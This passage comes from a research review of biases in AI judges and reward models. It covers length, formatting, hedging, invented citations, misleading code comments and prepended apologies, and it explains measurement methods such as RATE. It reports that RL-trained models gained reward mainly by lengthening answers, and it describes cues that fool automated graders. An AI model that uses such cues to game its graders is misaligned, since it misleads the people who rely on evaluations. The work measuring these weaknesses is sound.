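The subtraction makes a large difference to some of CALM's own results. GPT-4-Turbo kept 85.8% of its verdicts when the prompt named the models that had supposedly written the answers, and 85.6% on a plain repetition, so the names had no measurable effect even though about 14% of verdicts changed. Swapping the order of the answers left 81.8% of verdicts unchanged, 3.8 points fewer than plain repetition. Emotional rewriting had a much larger effect. On the factual questions used for that test, GPT-4-Turbo kept 99.0%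 of its verdicts on a plain repetition and 65.3% with emotional rewriting, a difference of 33.7 points.

Newer judges are still noisy. Lukassen and colleagues tested five from 2026, which repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts on open-ended questions. The bias sensitivity rate is not corrected for this noise, so chance could account for a good part of a rate near 10%. After correction for noise, the 2026 judges reacted wrongly to about 9 to 11 prompts in 100 on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o from 2024. The newer judges had lost almost all their sensitivity to the order of answers, but other biases had not weakened.

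Lukassen and colleagues call a result a bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval of the excess lies above 5 points. They acknowledge that this threshold is a judgment call, and they also report results for 2 and 10 points. Some threshold is useful because with thousands of prompts even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant.

### Why average scores mislead

Counting flips misses score changes that are too small to reverse a verdict, though these changes still matter in training. For several cues, including order and emotional tone, on about a fifth of prompts the median typed decision model's probability moved by more than 10 percentage points without changing its verdict.

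With a reward model, a researcher can look at the scores directly. The obvious method is to collect many answers and compare averages:

naive estimate = average score of answers with the feature − average score of answers without it

Answers that differ in one feature usually differ in others too. Suppose negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones, and a reward model lowers scores for typos but not for sentiment. The positive reviews will score higher on average, so the model will appear to reward positive sentiment. Collecting more reviews won't help, because the negative ones will still contain more typos.

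Researchers want to measure the average change in score when an answer gains a feature and nothing else changes. They don't have both versions of every answer, so a language model has to write the missing one, and language models usually change more than they were asked to.

### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, deal with these unwanted changes by having the model rewrite each answer twice. RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. The rewriting model first reverses the feature, then takes its own rewrite and reverses the feature back. The researchers compare the two rewrites and don't use the original's score at all. For an answer that starts without the feature, the estimate is

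score(rewrite with the feature) − score(second rewrite, without the feature)

For an answer that starts with the feature, RATE subtracts the first rewrite's score from the second's. It then averages the differences over all the answers.

One film review shows why it helps to compare two rewrites instead of comparing the original with a rewrite. The review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and the test is whether starting with a vowel affects its score, which it should not. The reward model gives the original −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to start with "Great" but also fixes the typos unasked, and the score rises to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The second rewrite starts with "It" again but keeps the corrected spelling. It also scores −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

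Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the correct effect on average under two main assumptions. The first is that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, GPT-4o must correct typos as readily when making a review negative as when making it positive. The second is that these changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. If correct spelling raised a positive review's score more than a negative one's, its effect would no longer cancel out.

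The researchers tested RATE where they knew, or could safely guess, the true effect. In the vowel experiment, they added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. As they added more, the naive estimate and the estimate from a single rewrite both moved further below zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero. They also used a program that detects positive sentiment in place of a reward model and measured the effect of length, which should be close to zero. When they made the positive reviews in the sample longer on average, the naive estimate changed sharply, the single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate hardly moved. In a third test, on chatbot answers, the true effect of helpfulness was unknown but should not have depended on which answers were in the sample. RATE's estimate again varied the least as the sample changed.

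On real reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the "length bias" reported in reward models may be an artifact of comparing averages. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice for RATE cost about $60.

RATE's estimate is an average, so it could be near zero for a reward model that scores headings up in manuals and down in condolence letters. RATE also has difficulty isolating the effect of length. A model that lengthens an answer tends to add explanation, and may cut that explanation when it shortens the answer again. The explanation then changes along with length instead of cancelling out, so RATE would be measuring the total effect of a longer answer, in the previous section's terms, and not the effect of padding.

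### Edits that change more than the cue

RATE removes the average effect of unwanted changes, but most perturbation tests compare an original with a single edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that such tests need a baseline, because any edit also changes the wording, and models react to wording. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1%, and the difference could easily be chance. They propose comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many words. When they reanalyzed an earlier study of gender and writing style in medical questions this way, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method can still find real effects, since it confirmed a gender bias in a model that guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

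These models were answering questions, not grading, but the same objection applies to JudgeBiasBench. Its gender and race tests put an odd sentence before the better answer, with no neutral sentence for comparison. Reward models had rates of 18% to 55% on the race test, but without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of that is a reaction to race. Lukassen and colleagues included a neutral note, which described an assistant as a software engineer. Among the typed decision models, notes about race, sexuality or religion changed no more verdicts than the neutral note did.

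An edit can also change which answer is better. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user writes "I want to argue with you", and the better of two answers offers a civil debate. The rewriting model was asked only to make the worse answer look attractive, but it turned that answer into a well-organized guide to arguing. The guide was actually better than the offer of a debate, so the filter removed the pair.

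JudgeBiasBench's filter misses some of these pairs. Two doctoral students checked 100 rewritten pairs that had passed it and found that 97 had kept their order of quality. A perfect grader would change its verdict on the other three, so its bias sensitivity rate would be about 3%. For attractive formatting, 14 of 16 pairs had kept their order. That sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of Claude's 22.1% on formatting was good judgment. The students were also told never to count the added feature as a reason to prefer an answer, so their check can't show whether ordinary readers would have liked the formatted answer more.

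The problem may be worse in CALM's test of emotional tone, where both answers in each factual pair are correct but one is clearer and more coherent. Rewriting the clearer answer in a fearful or angry tone can easily make it less clear, and if it does, a grader may be right to change its verdict. Lukassen and colleagues found that such rewriting cut the median decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. They say that measuring how much of this drop is due to tone would require rewrites that keep clarity fixed.

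Notes and labels leave the answer itself unchanged, so we can be more confident that they don't affect its quality. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), human raters scored answers with and without added notes, such as a claim about what the majority thinks. An ordinary test might find no difference simply because there were too few ratings, so the researchers used an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that any difference is smaller than a stated limit, here 0.3 points. The human ratings passed for all four kinds of note, while the AI judge's scores fell by 0.57 to 1.56 points.

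### Filters that share the grader's biases

Most researchers can't pay people to check thousands of edits, so they use another AI model as the filter. If the filter also responds to the cue, it will rate the worse answer higher in exactly the pairs where the cue has the strongest effect, and the researchers will discard those pairs. The remaining pairs will make every grader with the same weakness look more robust than it is.

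JudgeBiasBench may have this problem with length. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which filtered the benchmark, clearly favored padded answers in Soumik's experiment. The length test lost 209 of 500 pairs, more than any other test. Some of those rewrites may have been faulty, but in other cases the padding may have changed Gemini's verdict. The race test lost 203 pairs even though the answers had not changed. In those cases, Gemini either disagreed with the human verdict from the start or reacted to the identity sentence.

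Filtering also makes a test easier, because it keeps only pairs on which a strong AI model agrees with people. Without cues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 79% to 95% accurate on the nine filtered tests and 74% to 80% accurate on the three unfiltered ones. Close calls are the easiest verdicts to flip. In Lukassen and colleagues' experiments, for most cues, the decision models reversed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those above 0.9. Harder pairs may therefore explain part of why Claude's rate is higher for majority opinion (19.5%) than for flattery (8.1%).

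Using a second filter from another company is a sensible check. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's filtering decisions on their training data with those of a large Qwen model and found 83.7% agreement, which they consider reassuring. But GPT-4o discarded only 11.9% of the pairs, and two filters that each discarded that share at random would agree about 79% of the time.

### Cues stronger than real ones

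Test designers often make cues cruder than anything in ordinary use so that graders can't miss them. In CALM, the judge reads an explicit statement that an assistant is a refugee or that 90% of people prefer an answer. In real text, as Lukassen and colleagues point out, identity shows through names, dialect or choice of topic. A grader could pass the crude test and still mark down text written in a dialect. CALM also uses invented citations, some of them implausible, so a grader that judges an answer less favorably because of one may be right to do so.

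JudgeBiasBench strengthens its text features further by changing both answers at once. Removing headings from the better answer and adding them to the worse one creates a wider gap than changing only one answer. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a grader has a weakness, but a poor way to estimate how many verdicts on a leaderboard are wrong, because that also depends on how often the cue appears and in which answers. If only the worse answer has the cue in 5% of real comparisons, and the cue reverses 20% of those verdicts, it makes about 1% of all verdicts wrong.

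## Length

Two of the three AI judges tested by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* almost always preferred an answer that repeated its list in different words. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the new version before the old one, so a list of five points became a list of ten. A judge failed if it called the longer answer better than the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%).

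All three judges declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so they could recognize exact repetition. They may have mistaken the reworded points for new ones, which would be a judgment error rather than a preference for length. The test can't distinguish between the two.

### Length in reinforcement learning

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning was due to length. They trained small Llama models on three tasks: general questions that need long answers (WebGPT), technical questions from Stack Exchange, and conversations with an assistant (RLCD). Answers became longer on all three tasks. On WebGPT, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments).

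Singhal and colleagues then sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each bin:

non-length gain = average over bins of (reward after training − reward before), weighted by the number of answers in each bin

On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only about 0.02 among answers of similar length. Gains not explained by length therefore made up 2.0% of the total, compared with 27.2% on RLCD and 53.4% on Stack Exchange, where answers were already near the length limit. The 2.0% is a rough figure because few WebGPT answers from before training were as long as those from after it. In a second run, which penalized the model more for departing from its starting behavior, the share was 15.1%.

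The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

AI judges compared the resulting answers with those the model gave before training. The table shows how often the new answers won. Its last column gives the result of generating eight answers from the original model and keeping the longest.

| Task | Trained with a reward model | Trained on length alone | Longest of eight answers |
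|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack Exchange | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Training on length alone did about as well as training with a reward model. The last column indicates that the judges were responding to more than length. On WebGPT, the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on length won 56% with answers averaging 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for departing from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptively. When they removed that penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, but hardly changed on Stack Exchange.

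### How a small skew enters a reward model

The preference data in these experiments favored longer answers only slightly. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack Exchange pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model based only on which answer was longer would give the longer WebGPT answer a bonus of ln(0.557 / 0.443), or 0.23 points. Yet when Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD.

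A small bonus for length can produce a high correlation between length and score if the reward model has learned little else. The WebGPT model predicted people's choices 61.5% of the time, not much better than the 55.7% from always picking the longer answer. Length could then account for most of the differences between its scores, even if those differences were small. In reinforcement learning, adding words is then an easier way to raise the score than being right more often.

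Singhal and colleagues tracked how confident the reward models became about each training pair. For most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed close, so the models had not learned which answer was better. They became confident mostly about pairs in which the longer answer was the preferred one. When they were confidently wrong, they had usually scored the longer answer higher. A minority of easy examples seems to have taught the models to rely on length.

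The overall skew can't be the whole cause. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers won and lost equally often, the correlation disappeared on WebGPT and Stack Exchange but only fell from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD.

### Desirability and information mass

None of this settles whether graders respond to words or to the information that comes with them. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that it is mainly the information. They split the quality that a grader perceives in an answer into two parts:

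quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the grader will accept the answer. It depends on features such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, given the question, and it grows with length. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy. An answer wins a comparison if its quality is higher than the other answer's, and a model's win rate is the share of questions on which it wins.

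To test this, the researchers had a 2023 version of GPT-4 answer the 805 questions in AlpacaEval under various instructions. The same model then judged those answers against its ordinary ones. Instructions to be biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of trivia pushed the win rate far below 50%, although the researchers kept entropy about the same. Tripling the length by pasting the ordinary answer three times also lowered the win rate. When they varied the amount of information instead, concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons and detailed ones won 65.8%.

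They also had GPT-4 write answers within set word limits. Its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words, were again the opponents.

| Word limit | Average words | Average entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

The win rate fell in the longest group although entropy was still rising. Hu and colleagues attribute this to lower desirability, for example because very long answers are less consistent. That may be right, but they never measured desirability separately, so they could attribute any result that entropy doesn't explain to desirability. Entropy also doesn't distinguish useful from useless information, since the answers full of trivia had about as much entropy as the ordinary ones.

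The comparison with people is more convincing. Twenty-five people working in technology judged the same kinds of answers and chose the concise ones 10.8% of the time and the detailed ones 61.6% of the time. They disliked brevity even more than GPT-4 did and liked detail almost as much. If bias means departing from readers' preferences, most of GPT-4's preference for detailed answers was not bias. Ten reward models also scored detailed answers highest and concise ones lowest, with ordinary ones in between, but this is weak evidence of bias because people also preferred detail to brevity.

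Answers pasted three times had a much higher win rate when the judge was Llama 3 8B, a weaker model, than when it was GPT-4. Exact copies are hard to mistake for new information, so Llama 3 8B seems to have rewarded length itself.

Hu and colleagues also found that length played a smaller role in training than Singhal and colleagues had found. They studied Tülu 2 models before and after direct preference optimization, a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The largest model's win rate rose by 8.3 points against the standard AlpacaEval answers and by 7.0 points against answers of similar length. The smallest model gained 4.7 and 3.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained when the answers were similar in length, though the two comparisons used different opposing answers.

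### Reward models that penalize verbosity

Some newer reward models have the opposite problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For each problem, they had Llama 3.1 8B write many solutions and kept one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one wrong solution, averaging 184. Llama then rewrote the correct solution to be much more verbose, averaging 477 words. They checked whether each reward model scored the concise correct solution above the wrong one, and then whether it did the same for the verbose version. An unbiased model should do equally well both times.

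| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution verbose | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they had similar lengths. It scored 83.7% on a test where the longer answer was correct because it preferred long answers. The four newer models all did worse when the correct solution was verbose. On at least a quarter of the problems, AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the correct solution when it was concise but not when it was verbose.

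Fein and colleagues attribute the decline to overcorrection, because the developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove a preference for verbosity. Some of the decline might be justified, since a small model wrote the verbose rewrites and could have introduced mistakes or made the reasoning harder to follow. But all five reward models scored the same rewrites, and the decline ranged from 7.5 to 25 points, so flaws in the rewrites are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

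The same models can appear to favor length in other data. On RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, longer answers tended to get higher scores from all five, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. Those figures pool answers to different questions, and questions that need long answers may also tend to get high scores. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same AlpacaEval question, the absolute correlation between length and reward averaged only 0.10. The 2023 reward models had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 in a similar comparison. The tasks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that newer reward models depend less on length.

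### Padding and missing content in newer judges

Judges have not all changed in the same way. In Soumik's padding test, which expanded answers from an average of 64 words to 178, three of the five judges still rewarded filler. The exceptions were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's score of −0.12 is a net six verdicts out of 50, so it is weak evidence that Claude penalizes length.

In the test with truncated answers, GPT-4o chose the complete version 96% of the time and Claude chose it every time, so neither model simply prefers short answers.

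In 16 of the 50 padding pairs, the model that was asked to expand an answer made it shorter instead. Soumik therefore scored each pair by which answer was actually longer, regardless of which was meant to be. An earlier analysis had confused length with the answer's position and concluded that every judge preferred concise answers.

The prompt can also change a judge's length preference. When Soumik asked GPT-4o to reason step by step before its verdict, its score moved from −0.04 to +0.26, a clear preference for longer answers. Claude's moved from −0.12 to +0.06. Soumik suggests that a more elaborate prompt may lead a judge to see the longer answer as more thorough. A length test with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves with another.

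Some AI judges favor longer answers more than people do, and others favor them less. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of judges in several languages, GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers 11.3 points more than people did and Llama 3.3-70B 9.9 points more, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favored them about 2 points less. When people called a comparison a tie but the judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. That share ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish, so results in one language may not hold in another.

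### Why JudgeBiasBench still finds a preference for length

Length still overturns many verdicts in JudgeBiasBench. Zhou and colleagues pad only the worse answer, so a grader that dislikes verbosity will pass their length test. Their results are therefore compatible with the finding that some Skywork reward models penalized verbosity on GSM8K. Two Skywork models from the same generation had the lowest overall bias sensitivity rates of any reward models in JudgeBiasBench.

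The direction shows up only when longer answers are sometimes better and sometimes worse. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that grade answers about images, uses a signed measure:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

Suppose one grader is right 90% of the time when the better answer is longer and 70% of the time when it is shorter. Its length bias is +20 points. A second grader with those figures reversed has a bias of −20 points, but a test that only pads the worse answer would show 90% accuracy and not reveal the grader's bias toward shorter answers.

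JudgeBiasBench also changes both answers, which widens the gap in length. *OffsetBias* (2024) reports that length began to sway one judge only when the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one. Many of the graders in JudgeBiasBench are small or date from 2023 and 2024, and such graders showed the clearest preferences for length in the other experiments.

### Padding, information and legitimate detail

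"Length bias" can refer to three different faults. One is that a grader may reward padding, as Claude-v1 did when it preferred repeated lists. Researchers can detect this by adding words without adding content, and correct it by making the grader give less credit for length.

A grader may instead reward information that doesn't make the answer better. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, the less informative answer was better in 32% of the original pairs, because correctness decided those cases. Judges were right more than 65% of the time on these pairs, but their accuracy fell to slightly above chance after the researchers rebalanced the data so that the less informative answer was better in half the pairs. Always choosing the more informative answer would have scored 68% and then 50%, so the judges did little better than that rule. Penalizing word count wouldn't reliably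 fix this, because a short answer can also be full of impressive but wrong detail.

Finally, a grader may penalize legitimate detail, as the newer reward models did with worked solutions. Adding a length penalty to such a grader would make this bias worse.

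## Formatting, tone, citations and comments

Four of the five judges that Soumik tested responded more strongly to Markdown than to padding, and the fifth, Llama 3.3-70B, responded more strongly to padding. Each judge compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose, shown in varying order. The share of verdicts for the Markdown answer minus the share for the plain one was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

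Only the layout differed in these pairs, so the judges could have called them ties. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether irrelevant cues led judges to choose wrong answers over right ones. For three of the tests in the table, the researchers started with a right and a wrong answer to each question, then had a Llama model add a cue to the wrong one and make the right one plain or hesitant. The test of emotional tone came from earlier work. The table shows how often three recent judges still chose the right answer.

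| Cue favoring the wrong answer | Questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented references and scholarly jargon | Common misconceptions | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| Positive tone | School science | 86.4% | 86.2% | 78.9% |
| Professional formatting | School math | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Assertive wording | Common misconceptions | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |

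The errors include any that the judges would have made without a cue. Even so, formatting rarely misled them on school math, where they could check the working. It seems to act mainly as a tie-breaker when a judge finds little other difference between two answers. Ordinary chatbot answers are harder to check, and Zhou and colleagues report that attractive formatting in JudgeBiasBench overturned between 12% and 62% of correct verdicts, depending on the grader.

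Reward models may learn their preference for lists and similar structure from people. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the data used to train the Skywork reward models. When only one answer in a pair had such structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

### Confident and hedged wording

Fein and colleagues tested how five reward models treat expressions of doubt. They used four sets of questions with known answers, covering school math, academic subjects, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer came in a direct version ("The answer is ...") and a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..."). They argue that a reward model capable of the task should score the versions in this order:

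correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ incorrect but hedged ≥ incorrect

So hedging is supposed to matter here, because it makes a right answer less useful but warns the reader about a wrong one. The Brier score, a common rule for scoring forecasts, gives the same order. In one version, a forecast earns 1 − (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If direct wording conveys 95% confidence and hedged wording 60%, a right answer earns about 1.00 when direct and 0.84 when hedged, and a wrong answer earns about 0.64 when hedged and 0.10 when direct.

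The reward models broke this order in two places. They often scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged right one. Hedging the correct answer cut their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The loss ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa, which was right only about half the time even without the hedging, to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time, lost 27.1 points. On the math questions, it chose the hedged right answer over the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

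They also penalized hedging on wrong answers, where it should have raised the score. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version on 0.7% of math questions and on at most 10% of the questions in any other set.

Judges have shown the same tendency. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that GPT-4o and every other judge tested marked answers down for expressing certainty or doubt, especially doubt. The newer judges in the table above did much better. They mostly chose a right answer that began with words like "It is possible that" over a wrong one presented as definitively established. Most of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested are also recent, so age doesn't explain the difference. But those reward models have at most 8 billion parameters and score answers without writing out any reasoning, either of which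 could make them depend more on wording.

### When hedging is diagnostic

A defender of the reward models could say that real writers hedge more when they are wrong, but as with an expert label, this evidence matters mainly to a grader that can't check the answer. If hedges are four times as common in wrong answers as in right ones, a hedge should lower a grader's estimate of the probability that an answer is right from 50% to 20%, but from 99% only to 96%.

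In the experiment, right and wrong answers received the same hedge, so it carried no information. The reward models could not have detected this, but their scores still don't fit the defense. Fein and colleagues separated the questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest from those on which it did not. In the second group, the model was in effect treating the right answer as wrong, so by the ideal order it should have preferred the hedged version. On math questions in this second group, the four newer reward models still preferred the direct version at least 99.4% of the time. AllenAI-Llama-8B came closer to the ideal on general-knowledge questions. It preferred the direct version 84.6% of the time when it had scored the right answer highest, and 23.5% of the time when it had not.

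The researchers also added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right answers and recorded which label earned the highest reward. A well-calibrated reward model would favor "high" on the questions it could answer and lower labels on the others. The correlation between the favored label and the model's own correctness was at most 0.35, and for DeBERTa it was about zero. Most of the penalty for hedging therefore looks like a reaction to the words. Training a chatbot on such rewards would discourage it from expressing doubt even when the doubt was justified.

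### Emotional tone, jargon and needless specifics

JudgeBiasBench tests the effect of emotional tone by adding emotion to the worse answer, as in "It is wonderful and exciting that 0.11 is greater than 0.9!" This overturned only 3% to 8% of correct verdicts by the four large general-purpose judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi-K2), but 51% of those by Prometheus, a small judge trained for grading. The test can't show whether judges also penalize emotion in better answers, because it doesn't add any to them. Ye and colleagues added emotion to better answers too, which makes it possible to look for such penalties.

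Graders differed more in their responses to unnecessary details than to any other stylistic feature in the benchmark. Adding such details to the worse answer reversed 1.4% of Kimi-K2's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Claude's, 69% of Prometheus's and 75% of those by Auto-J, another judge trained for grading. The benchmark's example suggests why. It changes the claim that 0.11 is larger than 0.9 to "0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90". A judge that can subtract has a second reason to reject the answer, but a weaker judge may treat the extra figures as a sign of careful work.

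Jargon can also appeal to AI graders. Bharadwaj and colleagues used pairs with technical rewrites, in which exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" instead of "helps maintain healthy blood pressure". They also used pairs with vague rewrites, which made many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. On both kinds of pair, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

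In the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer just 54.4% of the time. Across all five features in the study, including length, a feature's presence had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices on the test pairs and −0.12 with people's choices. The reward models seem to have learned a firm preference from a slight pattern in their training data.

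### References

Hou and colleagues studied citations with a mixed-effects logistic regression, a model that estimates the effect of several features at once while allowing those effects to vary between groups. Simplified, the version for SciArena is

log-odds of choosing A = b₁ × diversity + b₂ × number + b₃ × age + b₄ × length + b₅ × unique content + group adjustments

Each feature's value is the difference between answers A and B, in standard deviations. The adjustments allow for some models writing better answers than others, and for effects that differ by subject or type of question. Diversity is the entropy of the cited sources, so four citations score 2 if they are to four different papers and 0 if they are all to the same one.

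The researchers fitted the model to people's votes and separately to the verdicts of four judges: Llama 3.3-70B, Gemma 3-27B, Qwen3-30B and Skywork-Critic-70B, the only one trained for grading. An extra standard deviation of diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points among people and by 5.2 to 7.5 points among the judges. The effect of citations varied more by judge. An extra standard deviation in the number of citations lowered the chance of winning by 3.5 points among people, 2.1 with Llama and 12.8 with Skywork, and had no clear effect with Gemma or Qwen. Replacing Gemma with Skywork could therefore change a ranking because some models cite more than others. These are correlations, so an unmeasured feature that accompanies citations could explain some of the differences.

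A second dataset, ResearchQA, has only 169 usable comparisons, but its answers end with a numbered reference list, which sometimes doesn't match the citation numbers in the text. People penalized these mismatches by 10.1 points per standard deviation, and the judges showed no comparable penalty. Unlike people, the judges couldn't open the cited sources, but the mismatches were visible in the answers themselves.

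Hou and colleagues then damaged the reference list of one answer in each pair, but not its text. All four judges became less likely to choose the answer when its references had wrong past years, future years or titles with scrambled words. Each change lowered the likelihood by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Reassigning the links so that titles no longer matched their web addresses lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was clear for only two judges, although mismatched links may be the worst damage for a reader who wants to check a claim. Future years also had less effect on every judge than wrong past years, even though a future publication date is obviously false. The reference list evidently affects the judges' choices, but the size of the effect doesn't match how much the damage matters.

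A citation is evidence when someone has checked that the source exists and supports the claim. A judge without access to sources can only compare a citation with what it learned in training and check whether the details are consistent. If the model that wrote the answer attaches references to true and false claims alike, the references don't help the judge tell which claims are true.

Yin and colleagues' results show that invented references can sway AI graders. Their tests of invented references and of assertive wording both drew on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 99.0% of the time in the assertiveness test, so it could evidently identify most of the correct answers. Its accuracy fell to 78.8% in the test of invented references, and the references probably caused most of that drop. Gemma 4's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 51.0%, about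 what guessing would achieve.

Invented references don't always raise an answer's grade. They almost never misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet in JudgeBiasBench, and the decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested marked answers down for them. One possible reason is that each misconception question depends on a single factual claim, which a reference appears to settle, while two ordinary chatbot answers usually differ in several ways that a reference can't affect.

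### Comments in code

Code offers a stricter test, because a comment has no effect on what a program does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 2,000 programs that people had submitted to beginners' programming contests. Half were correct and half gave wrong answers. The programs covered C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. After removing all existing comments, the researchers changed each program in six ways:

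- *Authority*: a comment that an expert wrote the code.
- *Reverse authority*: a comment that a beginner wrote it.
- *Self-declared correctness*: the comment "correct code".
- *Misleading task*: two or three comments that misdescribe what the code does.
- *Variable renaming*: random strings of 24 letters in place of variable names.
- *Illusory complexity*: an extra function that the program never uses.

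Judges saw one program at a time, reasoned step by step and decided whether it did the task. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of programs each judge called correct, averaged over correct and incorrect programs in the four languages other than Go. A perfectly robust judge would show zero change throughout.

| Cue | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
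|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared correctness | +9.0 | +9.2 | +16.8 | +25.6 |
| Variable renaming | +2.9 | +5.6 | +8.4 | +1.1 |
| Authority | +1.9 | +0.6 | −1.1 | −1.8 |
| Illusory complexity | −2.6 | +2.8 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| Reverse authority | −5.7 | −3.6 | −9.2 | −1.0 |
| Misleading task | −20.8 | −12.0 | −11.7 | −18.4 |

Claiming that an expert wrote the program could flip individual verdicts but had little effect on average. The words "correct code" alone had a much larger effect, and a claim that a beginner wrote the program hurt more than a claim of expertise helped. Misleading comments had the largest effect on GPT-4o and Gemini. Such comments would rightly count against a program in a review of code quality, because they would confuse the next programmer, but these judges had to decide only whether the program worked.

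With Gemini 2.0 Flash and Python programs, single-letter names made the judge less likely to call a program correct. Names of two or more random letters made it more likely to do so, and the effect grew with length up to the maximum of 48 letters. This is odd, because random names make code harder for people to read. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across judges, but adding eight raised the share of wrong programs that Gemini accepted from 36.5% to 53.4%. This is another form of the length bias described in the previous section.

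These judges were far from expert at the task. Without any cue, GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time, so it often had reason to be unsure. Models have since become much better at programming, so the figures may overstate how much a comment would influence a current judge.

### Apologies in safety grading

Chatbots usually apologize when they refuse a dangerous request, so an apology is a good sign that an answer is safe. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) put "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" before answers to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other dangerous subjects. They left the rest of each answer unchanged, so answers that had complied with a harmful request still contained the harmful text.

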